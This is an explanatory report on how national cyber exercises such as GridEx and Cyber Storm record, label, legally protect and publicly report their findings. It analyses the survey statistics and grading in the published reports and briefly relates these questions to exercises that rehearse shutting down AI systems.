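# What the public can learn from national cyber exercises: restricted after-action reports and how AI halt exercises should report

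## Who writes up a cyber exercise, and who may read the result?

A cyber exercise is a rehearsal for responding to an attack on computer systems. Organisers write a scenario, players respond to it much as they would at work, and evaluators watch and take notes. In a tabletop, the simplest kind, players talk through their decisions without operating any systems. In larger exercises, players carry out parts of their emergency plans or defend simulated networks, sometimes for days. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report on what they tested, what they observed and what should change. Many also release a public summary that leaves out sensitive detail. Outside assessors, meaning anyone who judges readiness without having taken part (an auditor, a legislator, a journalist, a researcher), often have only that summary.

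GridEx simulates cyber and physical attacks on the North American power grid. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) runs it every two years. E-ISAC is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Most players take part through distributed play, in which each organisation runs its own version of a shared scenario at its own site. A tabletop exercise for executives follows. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* puts participation in 2023 at more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations. The American Public Power Association (2025), a trade body for publicly owned utilities, counted more than 370 organisations in GridEx VIII in November 2025. SecurityWeek attributed the rise partly to new ways of taking part.

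Cyber Storm is a series of exercises, mandated by Congress, that covers many industries at once. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs it every two years. The first exercise, in February 2006, involved over 115 organisations, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*, a short history of the series. In a planning sheet for the ninth exercise, CISA (2022) told prospective players that they would stay at their normal workplaces while a control cell in the Washington area sent them "injects", messages describing what the simulated attack had done to their organisation. Players do not touch live systems. CISA planned to bring 2,000 owners and operators of critical infrastructure into Cyber Storm X in the fall of 2026, according to HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*.

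Locked Shields is closer to a contest. National teams defend the networks of an invented country against another team's real-time attacks, and the organisers score the defenders. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Tallinn, Estonia, has run it almost every year since 2010.

An AI halt exercise rehearses stopping AI systems in an emergency and running services without them. For example, a developer might practise cutting off every running copy of a model, on its own machines and its customers', or a hospital might switch off its triage software for a shift and go back to nurses and paper. Either would produce the same kinds of findings as a cyber exercise, such as who had the authority to act, how long they took and what broke, and its organiser would have to decide who may read them.

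### From an evaluator's note to a list of fixes

American exercise planners have a standard procedure, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency maintains. Suppose, for example, that a utility takes part in a grid exercise. Its plan calls for operators to isolate a compromised control server within 15 minutes of confirming an intrusion. The plan also requires a manager's approval. The operators confirm the intrusion at 10:15, but nobody reaches the manager until 10:55.

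Whether those 40 minutes become a finding depends partly on what the planners wrote weeks before. Under HSEEP they draw up exercise evaluation guides, forms that list the tasks evaluators should look for and the target for each one. Each target specifies an action, the size of the job and a time limit. If the control room's guide says only "operators notify partners" and omits the 15-minute target, the evaluator may well write down who rang whom but not the delay.

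HSEEP has evaluators work in a "non-attribution environment". In practice, if an operator keeps dialling the wrong number and the evaluator records it, the note describes what the control room did and leaves out the operator's name. As soon as play stops, a facilitator leads the players through a hotwash, a discussion to collect first impressions. The players might explain, for example, that the manager was on leave and the plan's phone list gave nobody else. They also fill in feedback forms. Then the evaluators hold their own debrief with the controllers, the staff who feed the scenario to the players.

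The evaluators combine everybody's notes into one timeline, compare it with the plan and look for the source of any gap. HSEEP separates event reconstruction, which establishes who did what, when and where, from root-cause analysis, which explains why. In this case the root cause is easy to find, because the only approver had no deputy. The evaluators then classify each observation as a strength or an area for improvement. These categories do not indicate severity, although HSEEP encourages writers to add data on consequences and the likelihood of a repeat where they can. It also asks for a direct statement of the issue with a brief analysis and the impact. That favours "isolation took 40 minutes against a target of 15", but "approval procedures could be streamlined" would also count as an area for improvement.

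The evaluation team now drafts the after-action report. HSEEP doesn't specify how many people should write it. *Managing an Exercise Program*, Riecker's guide for practitioners, recommends one or two, working from the evaluators' guides and notes. It says they may combine some observations to make the report shorter and easier to read. That is good editorial advice, but combining observations is also the first point at which a detail such as one utility's 40 minutes can be lost in a general remark about approvals.

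The draft goes to the exercise director, who sends it to the organisations that took part. Senior leaders there review and confirm the observations. The participants then hold an after-action meeting to reach "final consensus" on strengths, weaknesses, and what to do about them. The organisations under test therefore check the text before it is final. This is reasonable, because a utility knows its own plan better than a visiting evaluator does and can catch mistakes, but it also means that the utility has accepted the final wording. GridEx has a similar stage. After GridEx VII, held in November 2023, the executives from the tabletop met again in late March and agreed on E-ISAC's recommendations, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*.

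The same meeting produces the corrective actions, which are specific fixes with an owner and a deadline. Under HSEEP, each one should be measurable and achievable within a stated time. For the control room, the operations manager might have until 1 March to name two deputies who can approve isolation, and might have to test the phone list every quarter. The corrective actions together form an improvement plan, often an appendix to the report. HSEEP calls for each action to be tracked until it is complete and for the participating organisations to keep their own senior leaders informed, but it gives outsiders no role in this process.

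HSEEP's evaluation chapter ends with the finished report going to planners, participants and other preparedness stakeholders "as appropriate", and it doesn't provide for a public version. The standard report template, *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), has a slot for a protective marking at the top of the page, above the exercise's name. Organisers who want a public version have to add that step themselves. CISA did so for Cyber Storm IX, promising in its planning sheet to develop the findings with participants and publish a final report on its website. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC released a lessons-learned report on GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026, a little over three months after the exercise. A document's title may not show whether it is the public version, since CISA's public document on Cyber Storm IX is also called an after-action report.

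The organiser writes up the exercise, with the consent of the organisations it tested. The public learns of the 40 minutes only if the figure remains after the evaluation guide, the drafting, the participants' review and one more edit.

### Labels between sender and recipient

Many people handle the finding along the way. People in cybersecurity commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may share information. According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, a British government body, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, created it in 1999. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who handle computer attacks, now maintains it. The current standard, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four official labels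 and a stricter variant of AMBER that works as a fifth. The table applies each of the five to the control-room finding, assuming that the utility sent it to E-ISAC. The rules for information-sharing centres come from CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022).

| Label | Who may read it | What happens to the 40-minute finding |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; in a meeting, the people present | It stays with the people who received it |
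| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation, on a need-to-know basis | E-ISAC staff may read it, but may not forward it to member utilities without permission |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, on a need-to-know basis | E-ISAC may pass it to member utilities that need it to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, though never through public channels | Other utilities and security specialists may read it; nobody may post it on an open website |
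| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | It can go into the public summary |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender. In this example, the slow utility therefore controls who learns that it was slow. A recipient may still act on information without sharing it. CISA's guide, for example, allows a security team to use an AMBER+STRICT document to protect other organisations as long as it doesn't share the document. Advice can therefore spread across an industry, and into a public summary, without the evidence that prompted it.

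Under CISA's guide, listeners should treat a spoken remark as TLP:CLEAR if the speaker gives no label, so an organiser who wants a closed hotwash has to announce that at the start.

In August 2022, FIRST published version 2.0 of the Traffic Light Protocol, which renamed the most open label from TLP:WHITE to TLP:CLEAR and made TLP:AMBER+STRICT official. CISA described the new name as more inclusive and easier to understand, since most English speakers know what "cleared for publication" means. The agency adopted the new version on 1 November 2022. Both labels mean that a document is for everyone, so CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022), which is dated August 2022 and marked TLP:WHITE, is public.

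"Unlike formal classification systems, TLP is not legally binding," according to a CISA alert (2022). Somebody who posts a TLP:RED document online will lose the sender's trust and probably won't be invited to the next meeting, but there is no legal penalty unless a contract or statute also covers the document. FIRST adds that its labels are not intended to affect freedom of information laws. Federal agencies honour the labels on information that companies volunteer, but only "when not in conflict with existing law or policy", according to the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024). A TLP:RED email in an agency's files is still an agency record, so the agency needs a better reason than the label to refuse a journalist's request for it.

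Classification is a government's legal marking of information as secret, with penalties for unauthorised disclosure. In the United States, a 2009 executive order sets three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), allows only designated officials to apply them, and limits them to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Criminal statutes, including the Espionage Act, punish leaks. Under HSEEP, planners specify what clearance evaluators need when an exercise involves classified material, and a utility engineer without that clearance may be unable to read a finding about their own control room. NATO has a separate set of markings for its exercises.

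### What US law keeps closed

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Four of these matter most for exercises. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information supplied by a company, which could include much of what utilities write about their own weaknesses. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, and agencies often use it to withhold drafts, so a draft written before participants review the report may be harder to obtain than the final version. The agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so requesters tend to receive pages with some passages blacked out.

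Three other statutes work mainly through exemption 3, and they differ in what they cover and in how long they last.

Congress added a category called critical electric infrastructure information to the Federal Power Act in 2015. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, or the Secretary of Energy may apply this designation to sensitive information about the grid that a federal agency has produced or received. Designated information is exempt from disclosure under FOIA and under state and local records laws. The designation lasts at most five years unless the government renews it. A GridEx finding that FERC received and designated in 2021 could therefore become available in 2026, but someone would have to know that the record exists and request it, and another exemption might still apply.

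Protected critical infrastructure information has no such time limit. Under a 2002 law, a company that voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of its infrastructure can ask for protection in an attached statement. If the department accepts, the submission is exempt from FOIA and state records laws, and litigants may not use it directly in a civil suit without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can be fired, fined and imprisoned for up to a year. The protection covers only the submission, so the public can still request the same facts from an agency that learned them some other way.

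The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (here "the 2015 Act", since the agency CISA has the same initials) covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, which are roughly the signs of an attack and the means of stopping it. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, companies that share such information get an exemption from FOIA disclosure, limits on liability and safeguards for legal privilege. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* adds antitrust protection and restrictions on how regulators may use the information. A vulnerability found during an exercise could fall under the 2015 Act, but a finding that a manager was on leave and a phone list was out of date hardly would. The 2015 Act therefore probably protects an exercise's technical findings better than its organisational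 lessons, which are often what an outside assessor most wants to know.

As of early December 2026 the 2015 Act is in force but due to expire within days. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, shortly before GridEx VIII, and has since renewed it for short periods. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine records the February renewal in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) and complains that repeated short extensions and lapses make it hard for companies to plan. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). The obstacle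 is Rand Paul, chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who will not support a long extension without an amendment on government pressure over online speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) suggests that the decision on a long extension could fall to the next Congress.

It is unclear how much the uncertainty matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the doubt may have put off newcomers. The Act would still protect information that companies shared before it expired, so a lapse on 11 December would affect future exercises but not past ones. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover a lot of what companies need to share about AI, but that Congress should add new ones, for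 instance for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A company that finds a fault in its shutdown procedure during an AI halt exercise has even less reason to be sure that the Act applies.

FOIA covers records that federal agencies hold. CISA, which organises Cyber Storm, is a federal agency, so a requester can ask it for its own records of the exercise and argue about exemptions. NERC, which runs GridEx, is a private, non-profit corporation. FERC certified it, oversees it and approves its standards, but FOIA does not cover its files. A request about GridEx can obtain only what FERC, the Department of Energy, CISA or another agency happens to hold, perhaps a briefing or an official's notes from the executive tabletop. It cannot obtain any participants' answers that E-ISAC has kept. State records laws cover city-owned utilities,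 so a requester might get something from them, except where the federal designation for electric infrastructure overrides those laws.

### Three reasons why a finding may be missing

If a public summary doesn't mention slow approvals, the approvals may have been quick. The organiser may also have withheld the finding, merged it into an average, or never collected it.

When a finding is missing from a public report, people usually think of withholding. Somebody recorded the 40 minutes, and a TLP label, a statute or the organiser's own judgement kept them out of the public version. Whether the organiser had good grounds is a separate, contested question. The finding still exists in a file, so an outside assessor may yet learn of it. A designation can expire, an agency can lose an argument over an exemption, an auditor with the right access can read the original, and sometimes somebody leaks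 it.

Merging observations leaves no such gap, so it is harder to notice. Suppose 350 of 370 organisations isolate the compromised server on time and the other 20 take more than an hour. "Most participants isolated affected systems promptly" would be true, but useless to anyone who lives in an area served by one of the 20. A writer may merge observations without meaning to hide anything, perhaps to save space, as Riecker suggests, or because the organiser wants lessons that apply to everybody. CISA says the findings in its *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), apart from one on cloud security, are meant to inform improvement work and have "broad applicability". After merging, the detail survives only in the underlying notes, for as long as somebody keeps them.

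The third case is the worst for anyone trying to reconstruct what happened. HSEEP describes the limits of each way of gathering evidence. Direct observation takes a lot of people when many sites play at the same time, as hundreds of organisations do in GridEx. Feedback forms are cheap, but the answers vary in quality and leave little chance to follow up. Interviews are hard to schedule in the days after an exercise. CISA drew its Cyber Storm IX findings from discoveries during the design phase, observation during play, questionnaires and post-exercise events, and a questionnaire can capture only what respondents noticed and were willing to write down. If nobody in the control room looked at the clock, the 40-minute figure is in no file at any level of secrecy, and no records request or leak will produce it. To capture it, the organisers needed to ask for it in the evaluation guide before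 the exercise.

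## What do the public GridEx reports show, and what do they leave out?

NERC has written up every GridEx since the first, in November 2011. The reports contain a good deal about the simulated attacks and about what utility executives would want from government in a crisis. They don't show how well any utility coped or how long anything took. If the control room with the absent manager had belonged to a GridEx player, its 40 minutes would not appear in the public report.

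E-ISAC cannot report much of what happens during distributed play because it has no evidence of it. Some other details probably disappear when E-ISAC merges observations, and participants keep others to themselves. Classification does not explain the gap, since *GridEx IV* (Lawrence, 2018), a briefing to state utility regulators by E-ISAC's director at the time, described the series as unclassified.

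### Scenarios, policy and the organiser's own tools

The public GridEx reports describe the exercise scenarios in detail. In its report on GridEx VII, held in 2023, E-ISAC named the telemetry protocol involved (the format control centres use to exchange readings from the grid), the region under attack and the operator of that region's electricity market. The GridEx VIII report was published in March 2026. Its scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to a press account, RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026).

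NERC's *GridEx III Report* (2016) describes how the November 2015 exercise was structured. Play ran in four "moves" of four hours each. The clock matched real time for the first three moves, then jumped forward so that players could plausibly have worked out some countermeasures before the fourth. More than 80 injects prompted the players. Organisations could choose among several cyberattacks on their industrial control systems. One was a watering hole, in which attackers infect a website that their targets often visit. The others exploited software patches and remote access.

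NERC also stated that the scenario excluded restarting a dead grid, which would have left some players with too little to do. An outside assessor can therefore tell that GridEx III gave no evidence about recovery from a total blackout.

The reports also describe the executive tabletop fairly fully. In 2015 it lasted six hours and brought together 32 utility executives and senior officials, including people from the White House, the Department of Energy, the Pentagon and the FBI. They discussed the order in which utilities should restore power. The supply that other generators need to start would come first, along with the lines and equipment that carry power, followed by communications, oil and gas, water treatment and hospitals. The executives also considered running the grid in a simpler, somewhat more expensive and less reliable way if attackers disabled the software that forecasts demand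 and dispatches power stations. They worried about utilities running out of cash, and about environmental and labour rules that might slow repairs.

Utilities lend each other repair crews after a storm, but they have no comparable reserve of people who can analyse malicious software. NERC wrote that the industry would probably need help from software suppliers, control-system vendors or the government.

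NERC also reported problems with its own tools. Players in 2015 found that new messages quickly buried older ones on the E-ISAC portal, the website through which utilities receive warnings, so urgent items were hard to pick out. They described some of the industry's reporting tools as redundant and slow, and said the people who most needed the information got no feedback. NERC recommended improving the portal, and testing the exercise software's capacity before the next GridEx.

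None of this exposes a particular utility. The organisers invented the scenario, the shortage of malware analysts affects the whole industry, and the portal belongs to E-ISAC.

### Why there are no results for individual utilities

Findings from distributed play are much less detailed. On communication, NERC wrote that GridEx III had highlighted the importance of good coordination, and advised organisations to review and practise using the documents that describe how they share information internally. The advice is sensible, but readers can't tell from it whether five organisations or 300 had lost track of who was informing whom.

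The design of the exercise accounts for part of this. Each active organisation could customise the scenario and simulate attacks on its own equipment. One utility might have dealt with a tampered patch in a single control centre while its neighbour lost several substations. If the first isolated the affected systems in 15 minutes and the second took 40, nobody could conclude that the first was better prepared. NERC also meant the scenario to overwhelm "even the most prepared organizations", so readers would have learned little from a simple pass mark.

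Some steps are common to most players, though. A utility under attack should tell E-ISAC, and one aim of GridEx III was to practise doing so. Because E-ISAC receives those messages, it could measure the time between an inject and the first report without access to any control room. It could then publish the median and the slowest tenth without naming any organisation. Customised scenarios would complicate the figures, since some injects are harder to recognise than others, but the public would have at least one number about response.

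Participants sometimes publish their own assessments of how they did. PJM runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market in a large part of the eastern United States. In slides on GridEx IV, PJM (2017) credited "decisive actions" by its own staff and by the operators of power lines and power stations, and concluded that its area "stood resilient against operational, physical and cyber injects". Outsiders can't do much with that claim, because it leaves out which systems stayed up, for how long, and what would have counted as failing. According to the slides, GridEx also supplied evidence of compliance with NERC's security standards, although NERC had promised not to use the exercise for enforcement. A company that uses an exercise as compliance evidence has some reason to describe it favourably.

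PJM planned to collect lessons from its own staff and outside participants, send a compiled version to NERC, and use the results to change its emergency procedures and its 2018 security exercise. PJM would therefore have more detailed information than NERC, which merges the compiled version with what other organisations have sent.

According to NERC (2012), the organisers designed the first GridEx to "validate the readiness" of the industry. By 2015 the exercise had four objectives: to practise responding to a crisis and recovering from it, to communicate better, to collect lessons and to involve senior leaders. Organisers can meet all four without reaching any conclusion about readiness. The newer aims are more realistic for an exercise of this kind, but anyone who wants to know whether the grid is ready needs another source.

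### How E-ISAC gathers its evidence

E-ISAC acknowledged in the GridEx VII report that it could not observe distributed play inside participating organisations. It relies on what they choose to report afterwards in a survey and written lessons.

Both sources have long been thin. Early in planning for GridEx III, NERC drew up a template for lessons learned and invited organisations to share their completed versions, which it would use without attribution. It received 25 reports, which it put at 24 percent of active utilities. That implies a little over 100 active utilities, if each report came from a single utility. The rest of the 364 participating organisations were observers, which read the material but did not respond to the attack, or bodies such as government agencies, police forces and suppliers.

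NERC called the number of reports relatively low and recommended that its planners ask participants about "any reluctance to share lessons learned". The promise of anonymity had evidently not been enough to persuade more participants to report. A utility's lawyers might have objected, or its staff might have been catching up on ordinary work after two days of play. The recommendation to ask was a good one because these two explanations call for different remedies.

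Eight years later the problem remained. Of the 252 organisations registered for GridEx VII, 82 answered E-ISAC's survey, or about a third.

In its report on GridEx VI, the 2021 exercise, E-ISAC explained that its findings on distributed play concerned the planning and conduct of the exercise and left out the lessons of each organisation. Several findings from GridEx III were of the same kind, such as a recommendation to start planning earlier. They help E-ISAC run a better GridEx, but they are not about the defence of the grid.

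Evidence from the executive tabletop is more complete. The participants sit in one discussion led by a facilitator, and in 2015 about 70 observers attended to give feedback, so very little can go unrecorded. But the executives only describe what they would do. A chief executive can promise to isolate a compromised control centre at once without finding out whether anyone can reach the manager who must approve it.

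### What 82 answers can establish

Among the organisations that answered the GridEx VII survey, 96% had involved their cyber security teams in the exercise. That figure covers only respondents, so it doesn't show that nearly all participants did the same.

The 96% is a share of the 82 organisations that answered, or about 79 of them. Another 170 did not answer. From the survey alone, the true share could be anywhere from 31% (79 of 252), if none of those 170 involved their cyber security teams, to 99% (249 of 252), if all of them did.

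The general rule is a weighted average:

true share = r × p + (1 − r) × q

Here r is the response rate (82 ÷ 252, or about 0.33), p is the share among organisations that answered, and q is the share among those that did not. The survey provides r and p but no information about q, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The gap between the lowest and highest possible values of the overall share is therefore always 1 − r, the proportion of organisations that did not answer. In GridEx VII that gap is about two thirds, whatever the question.

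The usual margin of error does not account for the fact that these 82 organisations selected themselves. If E-ISAC had picked 82 organisations at random and all of them had answered, the 96% would be accurate to within three or four points.

Some conclusions still hold. The table shows how the overall figure changes with the share of the 170 nonrespondents who would have said yes. The last column repeats the calculation for a hypothetical question to which only 60% of respondents (49 of 82) said yes.

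| Share among the 170 that did not answer | Overall share, if 96% of respondents said yes | Overall share, if 60% of respondents said yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 19% |
| 25% | 48% | 36% |
| 50% | 65% | 53% |
| 75% | 82% | 70% |
| 100% | 99% | 87% |

The weaker claim that *most* organisations in GridEx VII involved their cyber security teams is fairly safe. It would be false only if 47 or fewer (about 28%) of the 170 organisations that didn't answer the survey had involved theirs, and it is hard to see why so many would join a security exercise and leave out their security staff. The same claim based on the 60% result is far less safe. It would be false if 77 or fewer (45%) of the 170 would have said yes, and a 15-point gap between organisations that answer surveys and those that don't would be unremarkable.

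NERC observed in 2016 that the organisations that benefited most tended to be those that committed planners and players early. Those organisations are probably also the most likely to fill in the survey afterwards, so the results would tend to give too favourable a picture of the whole group. The effect could run the other way for some questions, because a utility with a serious complaint about the scenario has more reason to respond than one that had a quiet, satisfactory two days. The 82 answers can't show which way the error runs.

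A small follow-up survey could narrow the range. If E-ISAC chose 30 of the 170 at random, telephoned them until all had answered, and found that 24 of them (80%) had involved their cyber security teams, the best estimate for all 252 would be about 85%, give or take nine points. That range would be about 18 points wide instead of 68. Asking participants why they hold back, as NERC recommended in 2016 for the lessons-learned reports, might raise the response rate, but it would leave the same uncertainty about those who still didn't respond.

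Even a complete set of survey answers could show only that a cyber security team took part, not what it did. The answers are also self-reported, like PJM's slides, although E-ISAC adds the survey answers together.

### Where the 15,000 players came from

The best-known number from GridEx VII, its total of more than 15,000 participants, has the same weakness. It is an extrapolation from 70 answers. E-ISAC disclosed this in the report, but NERC gave the total as a plain fact in its press release.

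A simple extrapolation would multiply the average number of players per reporting organisation by 252, the total number of organisations. If 70 organisations reported about 4,200 players, the average would be 60 and the estimated total roughly 15,100. That estimate is sound only if the other 182 organisations had a similar average. If they averaged 20 players each, the real total was about 7,800. A single large utility can also shift the estimate, because each player reported by the 70 counts as 3.6 people in the total. If one of them enters 1,000 players, it adds 3,600 to the published figure.

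The estimate may still be about right, and E-ISAC might have made it more reliable by adjusting for the size of organisations. But a reader who sees only "more than 15,000 participants" will assume the figure is a count.

Earlier reports counted participants differently. The GridEx III figure of more than 4,400 covered only people who had registered with NERC, which noted that many organisations had also involved unregistered staff. Because 4,400 is a minimum and 15,000 is an estimate, comparing them does not establish that participation more than tripled in eight years.

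### How the reports grade the exercise

NERC grades the exercises in its own reports. For GridEx III it broke the four objectives into smaller ones, each with a measure of success, and marked every one "Achieved".

Several of these measures concern the size of the event. Two of the goals were to increase the number of participating organisations and individuals, and to increase the hours of continuing education that participants earned. Both were met. These are legitimate goals for an organiser that wants more utilities to practise, but they don't measure how well anyone responded.

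NERC also used the survey to assess the objective of improving communication, comparing the number of organisations that thought they had exercised their communications "very well" with the number in GridEx II. It rose by 20 percent for communication within organisations, by 17 percent for communication with neighbours and regional coordinators, and by 14 percent for communication with E-ISAC and NERC's own monitoring staff. In the category covering law enforcement and government, it rose by 11 percent for contacts outside the electricity sector. Communication with other critical industries did not improve, and NERC marked that category "Achieved" but noted the point for future work.

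These figures don't make clear whether "20 percent" means 20 percentage points or a fifth more than before. If 40% of respondents had said "very well" in 2013, the new share would be 60% on the first reading and 48% on the second. The bigger difficulty is that respondents were rating the exercise, not their own communications. An organisation could truthfully say that GridEx had exercised its communications very well because it had revealed that half the phone numbers were wrong.

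The same goes for the question about response plans, which asked players how well the scenario had let them exercise those plans. The share who chose "well" or "very well" was 84 percent for cyber security, 92 percent for physical security and 98 percent for operations. On the general question of whether GridEx III had met expectations, 62 percent chose "very well" and 38 percent "well". Even a popular event usually has one or two dissatisfied participants, so the absence of lower ratings suggests that they did not reply or that the form gave them little room to complain.

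The lessons-learned objective is the oddest case. NERC aimed to identify lessons that previous exercises had not, and it marked this goal "Achieved" based on the 25 reports. In the same passage, it called the number of reports relatively low and promised to work on the response rate. Both statements can be true, because 25 reports may well contain something new. But the rating shows how little evidence an organiser needs to meet a goal it worded itself.

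The later reports were similar. NERC published satisfaction scores for GridEx IV in 2017, and for GridEx V in 2019 it again marked objectives "Achieved".

Reporting attendance and feedback is defensible because GridEx is mainly a training event with volunteer players, and organisers normally judge training events that way. But NERC also describes GridEx as a test. In its release on GridEx VII, NERC wrote that the exercise had "tested operational and policy measures" that the industry would need to restore the grid after a severe attack. People who hear of a test will expect to learn the results, which attendance and satisfaction figures don't show.

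### Participation since 2013

The number of organisations taking part is the only figure that can be followed through the whole series. NERC counted 364 in 2015, 133 more than in 2013, so the 2013 total must have been about 230. The number was 526 for GridEx V in 2019, fell to 293 in 2021 and 252 in 2023, then rose to more than 370 in 2025. The 2023 total was the lowest since GridEx II a decade earlier, although the number of individuals had grown, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* (2024).

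The reported number of participants fell by more than half in four years. Some of them surely did drop out, as GridEx VI took place in November 2021, during the pandemic, when many utilities had other emergencies to think about. But the rules for registering and counting also changed over the series, which can change the total by itself. For example, if a holding company registers each of its six utilities in one exercise and signs up once as a group in the next, the count falls by five even though all six still take part.

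Organisations also take part to different degrees. The 2015 total included observers, who could read the planning documents and perhaps use them for their own tabletop exercises. GridEx III added 133 organisations, of which 87 were active players, so about a third of the growth came from observers. This shows growing interest, which is worth having, but the observers did not test their response to the scenario.

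The rebound in 2025, which was partly due to the new ways of taking part, raises the same question. SecurityWeek (2025) reported an increase in participants of nearly 50%, which matches the rise from 252 organisations to about 370 and so refers to organisations, not people. The organisers also reported a 70% increase in participation by smaller organisations. This is probably the most valuable change in the recent figures, since small utilities have fewer specialists and less chance to practise with their neighbours. How valuable it is depends on what the new options demanded of them, because an organisation would add one to the total whether it played for two full days or took part in a shorter, simpler version.

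The GridEx VIII report also contains a map of distributed play, reproduced by RTO Insider, with the number of participants in each state or province and the change since 2023. NERC counted organisations that operate in several states only where they have their headquarters. A state's count may therefore leave out a participating company that supplies much of its power but is based elsewhere, and include companies whose power lines are mostly outside the state. A state regulator who wants to know which local utilities took part will have to ask them.

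## How much do Cyber Storm and the National Level Exercises disclose?

CISA's public report on Cyber Storm IX names the participants. It ends with a list of more than 100 companies sorted by industry, followed by federal agencies, states and foreign partners. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs a National Level Exercise every two years and has released only fragments of the results, although Congress's researchers describe them as unavailable to the public. A few of the findings FEMA has released are more specific than most of CISA's.

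The Department of Homeland Security announced a public report on the first Cyber Storm in a *Fact Sheet* (2006) that September, seven months after the exercise. CISA, which is part of the department, has continued the practice of publishing. Its *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2021) and its reports on the 2022 and 2024 exercises are all labeled for public release, and each came out about five months after the exercise it covers.

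### What CISA published about Cyber Storm IX

Over 2,200 people from more than 200 organisations spent three days in April 2024 responding to a fictional group of attackers who exploited badly configured cloud services. The simulated attack affected food and agriculture companies most.

The list of names in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) helps show who took part and whom to ask for more. CISA counts 13 "participating and/or observing" states, but the list marks three as observers and three more with the word "seminar", so seven seem to have taken part in full. The list also includes seven water utilities, most of them public bodies. A local reporter could use a state records law to request what one of the public ones wrote about its own performance, though the utility might refuse on security grounds.

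The evidence behind the findings is harder to judge. CISA does not say how many questionnaires came back, so readers cannot estimate how far the answers might mislead, as they can for GridEx VII. It also gives nearly all quantities in words, reporting that "most" participants had not examined their contracts with cloud providers in depth before the exercise. In a group of 200 organisations, "most" could mean 101 or 190, and the group that answered was probably smaller than 200.

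One observation is firmer because it rests on what players did rather than what they reported about themselves. Staff from the cloud providers sat in the control cell to answer calls from players under attack, and they received considerably fewer inquiries than the planners had expected. CISA suggests that organisations may be slow to call their provider or may have prepared well enough not to need help, and notes that some had not discovered the cloud attack by the time play ended. Publishing the number of inquiries and the number of organisations that had found the attack would have helped readers choose between these explanations.

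The first of the eight findings, on the scenario itself, is that many cloud customers misunderstood which security tasks were theirs and which were their provider's. The second concerns weaknesses inside organisations. The other six are about communication: sharing threat information faster, reporting attacks to fewer agencies, coordination within the federal government and with other countries, the centres that pass warnings around an industry or a state, and knowing the right people before an attack.

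CISA's second finding was that organisations in every sector struggled with single points of failure, including the absence of experienced incident commanders or executives who could make decisions. The control room with the absent manager would have fitted this finding well. CISA also mentioned "critical lost time" when staff did not know whom to contact. A reader therefore learns that the problem is common, which is more than the GridEx reports offer, but not that any particular organisation lost 40 minutes because of it.

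Several findings record what participants wanted. The fourth, for example, is that the cybersecurity community "desires" simpler reporting of attacks to the government. CISA adds that organisations regarded it as the logical agency to receive those reports. They may well be right, since national plans already make CISA responsible for helping victims. But CISA organised the exercise, and this finding would enlarge its own role. CISA doesn't say how many organisations held this view or what the other agencies that now receive reports think.

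CISA did publish criticism of itself. Players who reported an incident during the exercise got no follow-up, and it was unclear who in CISA should deal with foreign partners. Participants also complained about the handling of sensitive information. Some held security clearances but still could not get information from federal agencies. When industry centres passed a member's report to the government, the government asked them not to share it with other members. Even participants from the intelligence agencies agreed that debates over Traffic Light Protocol labels took too long, and that much of the material came from public or private sources anyway.

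The first public account of the exercise was more positive. In April 2024, soon after play ended, the CISA official Eric Goldstein presented the exercise as a demonstration that government and industry could handle sensitive information together in a crisis (Livesay, 2024, *CISA cyber leader highlights info-sharing takeaways from Cyber Storm exercise*). Both accounts can be true, because people can cooperate but do so slowly. CISA did not publish the complaints until September.

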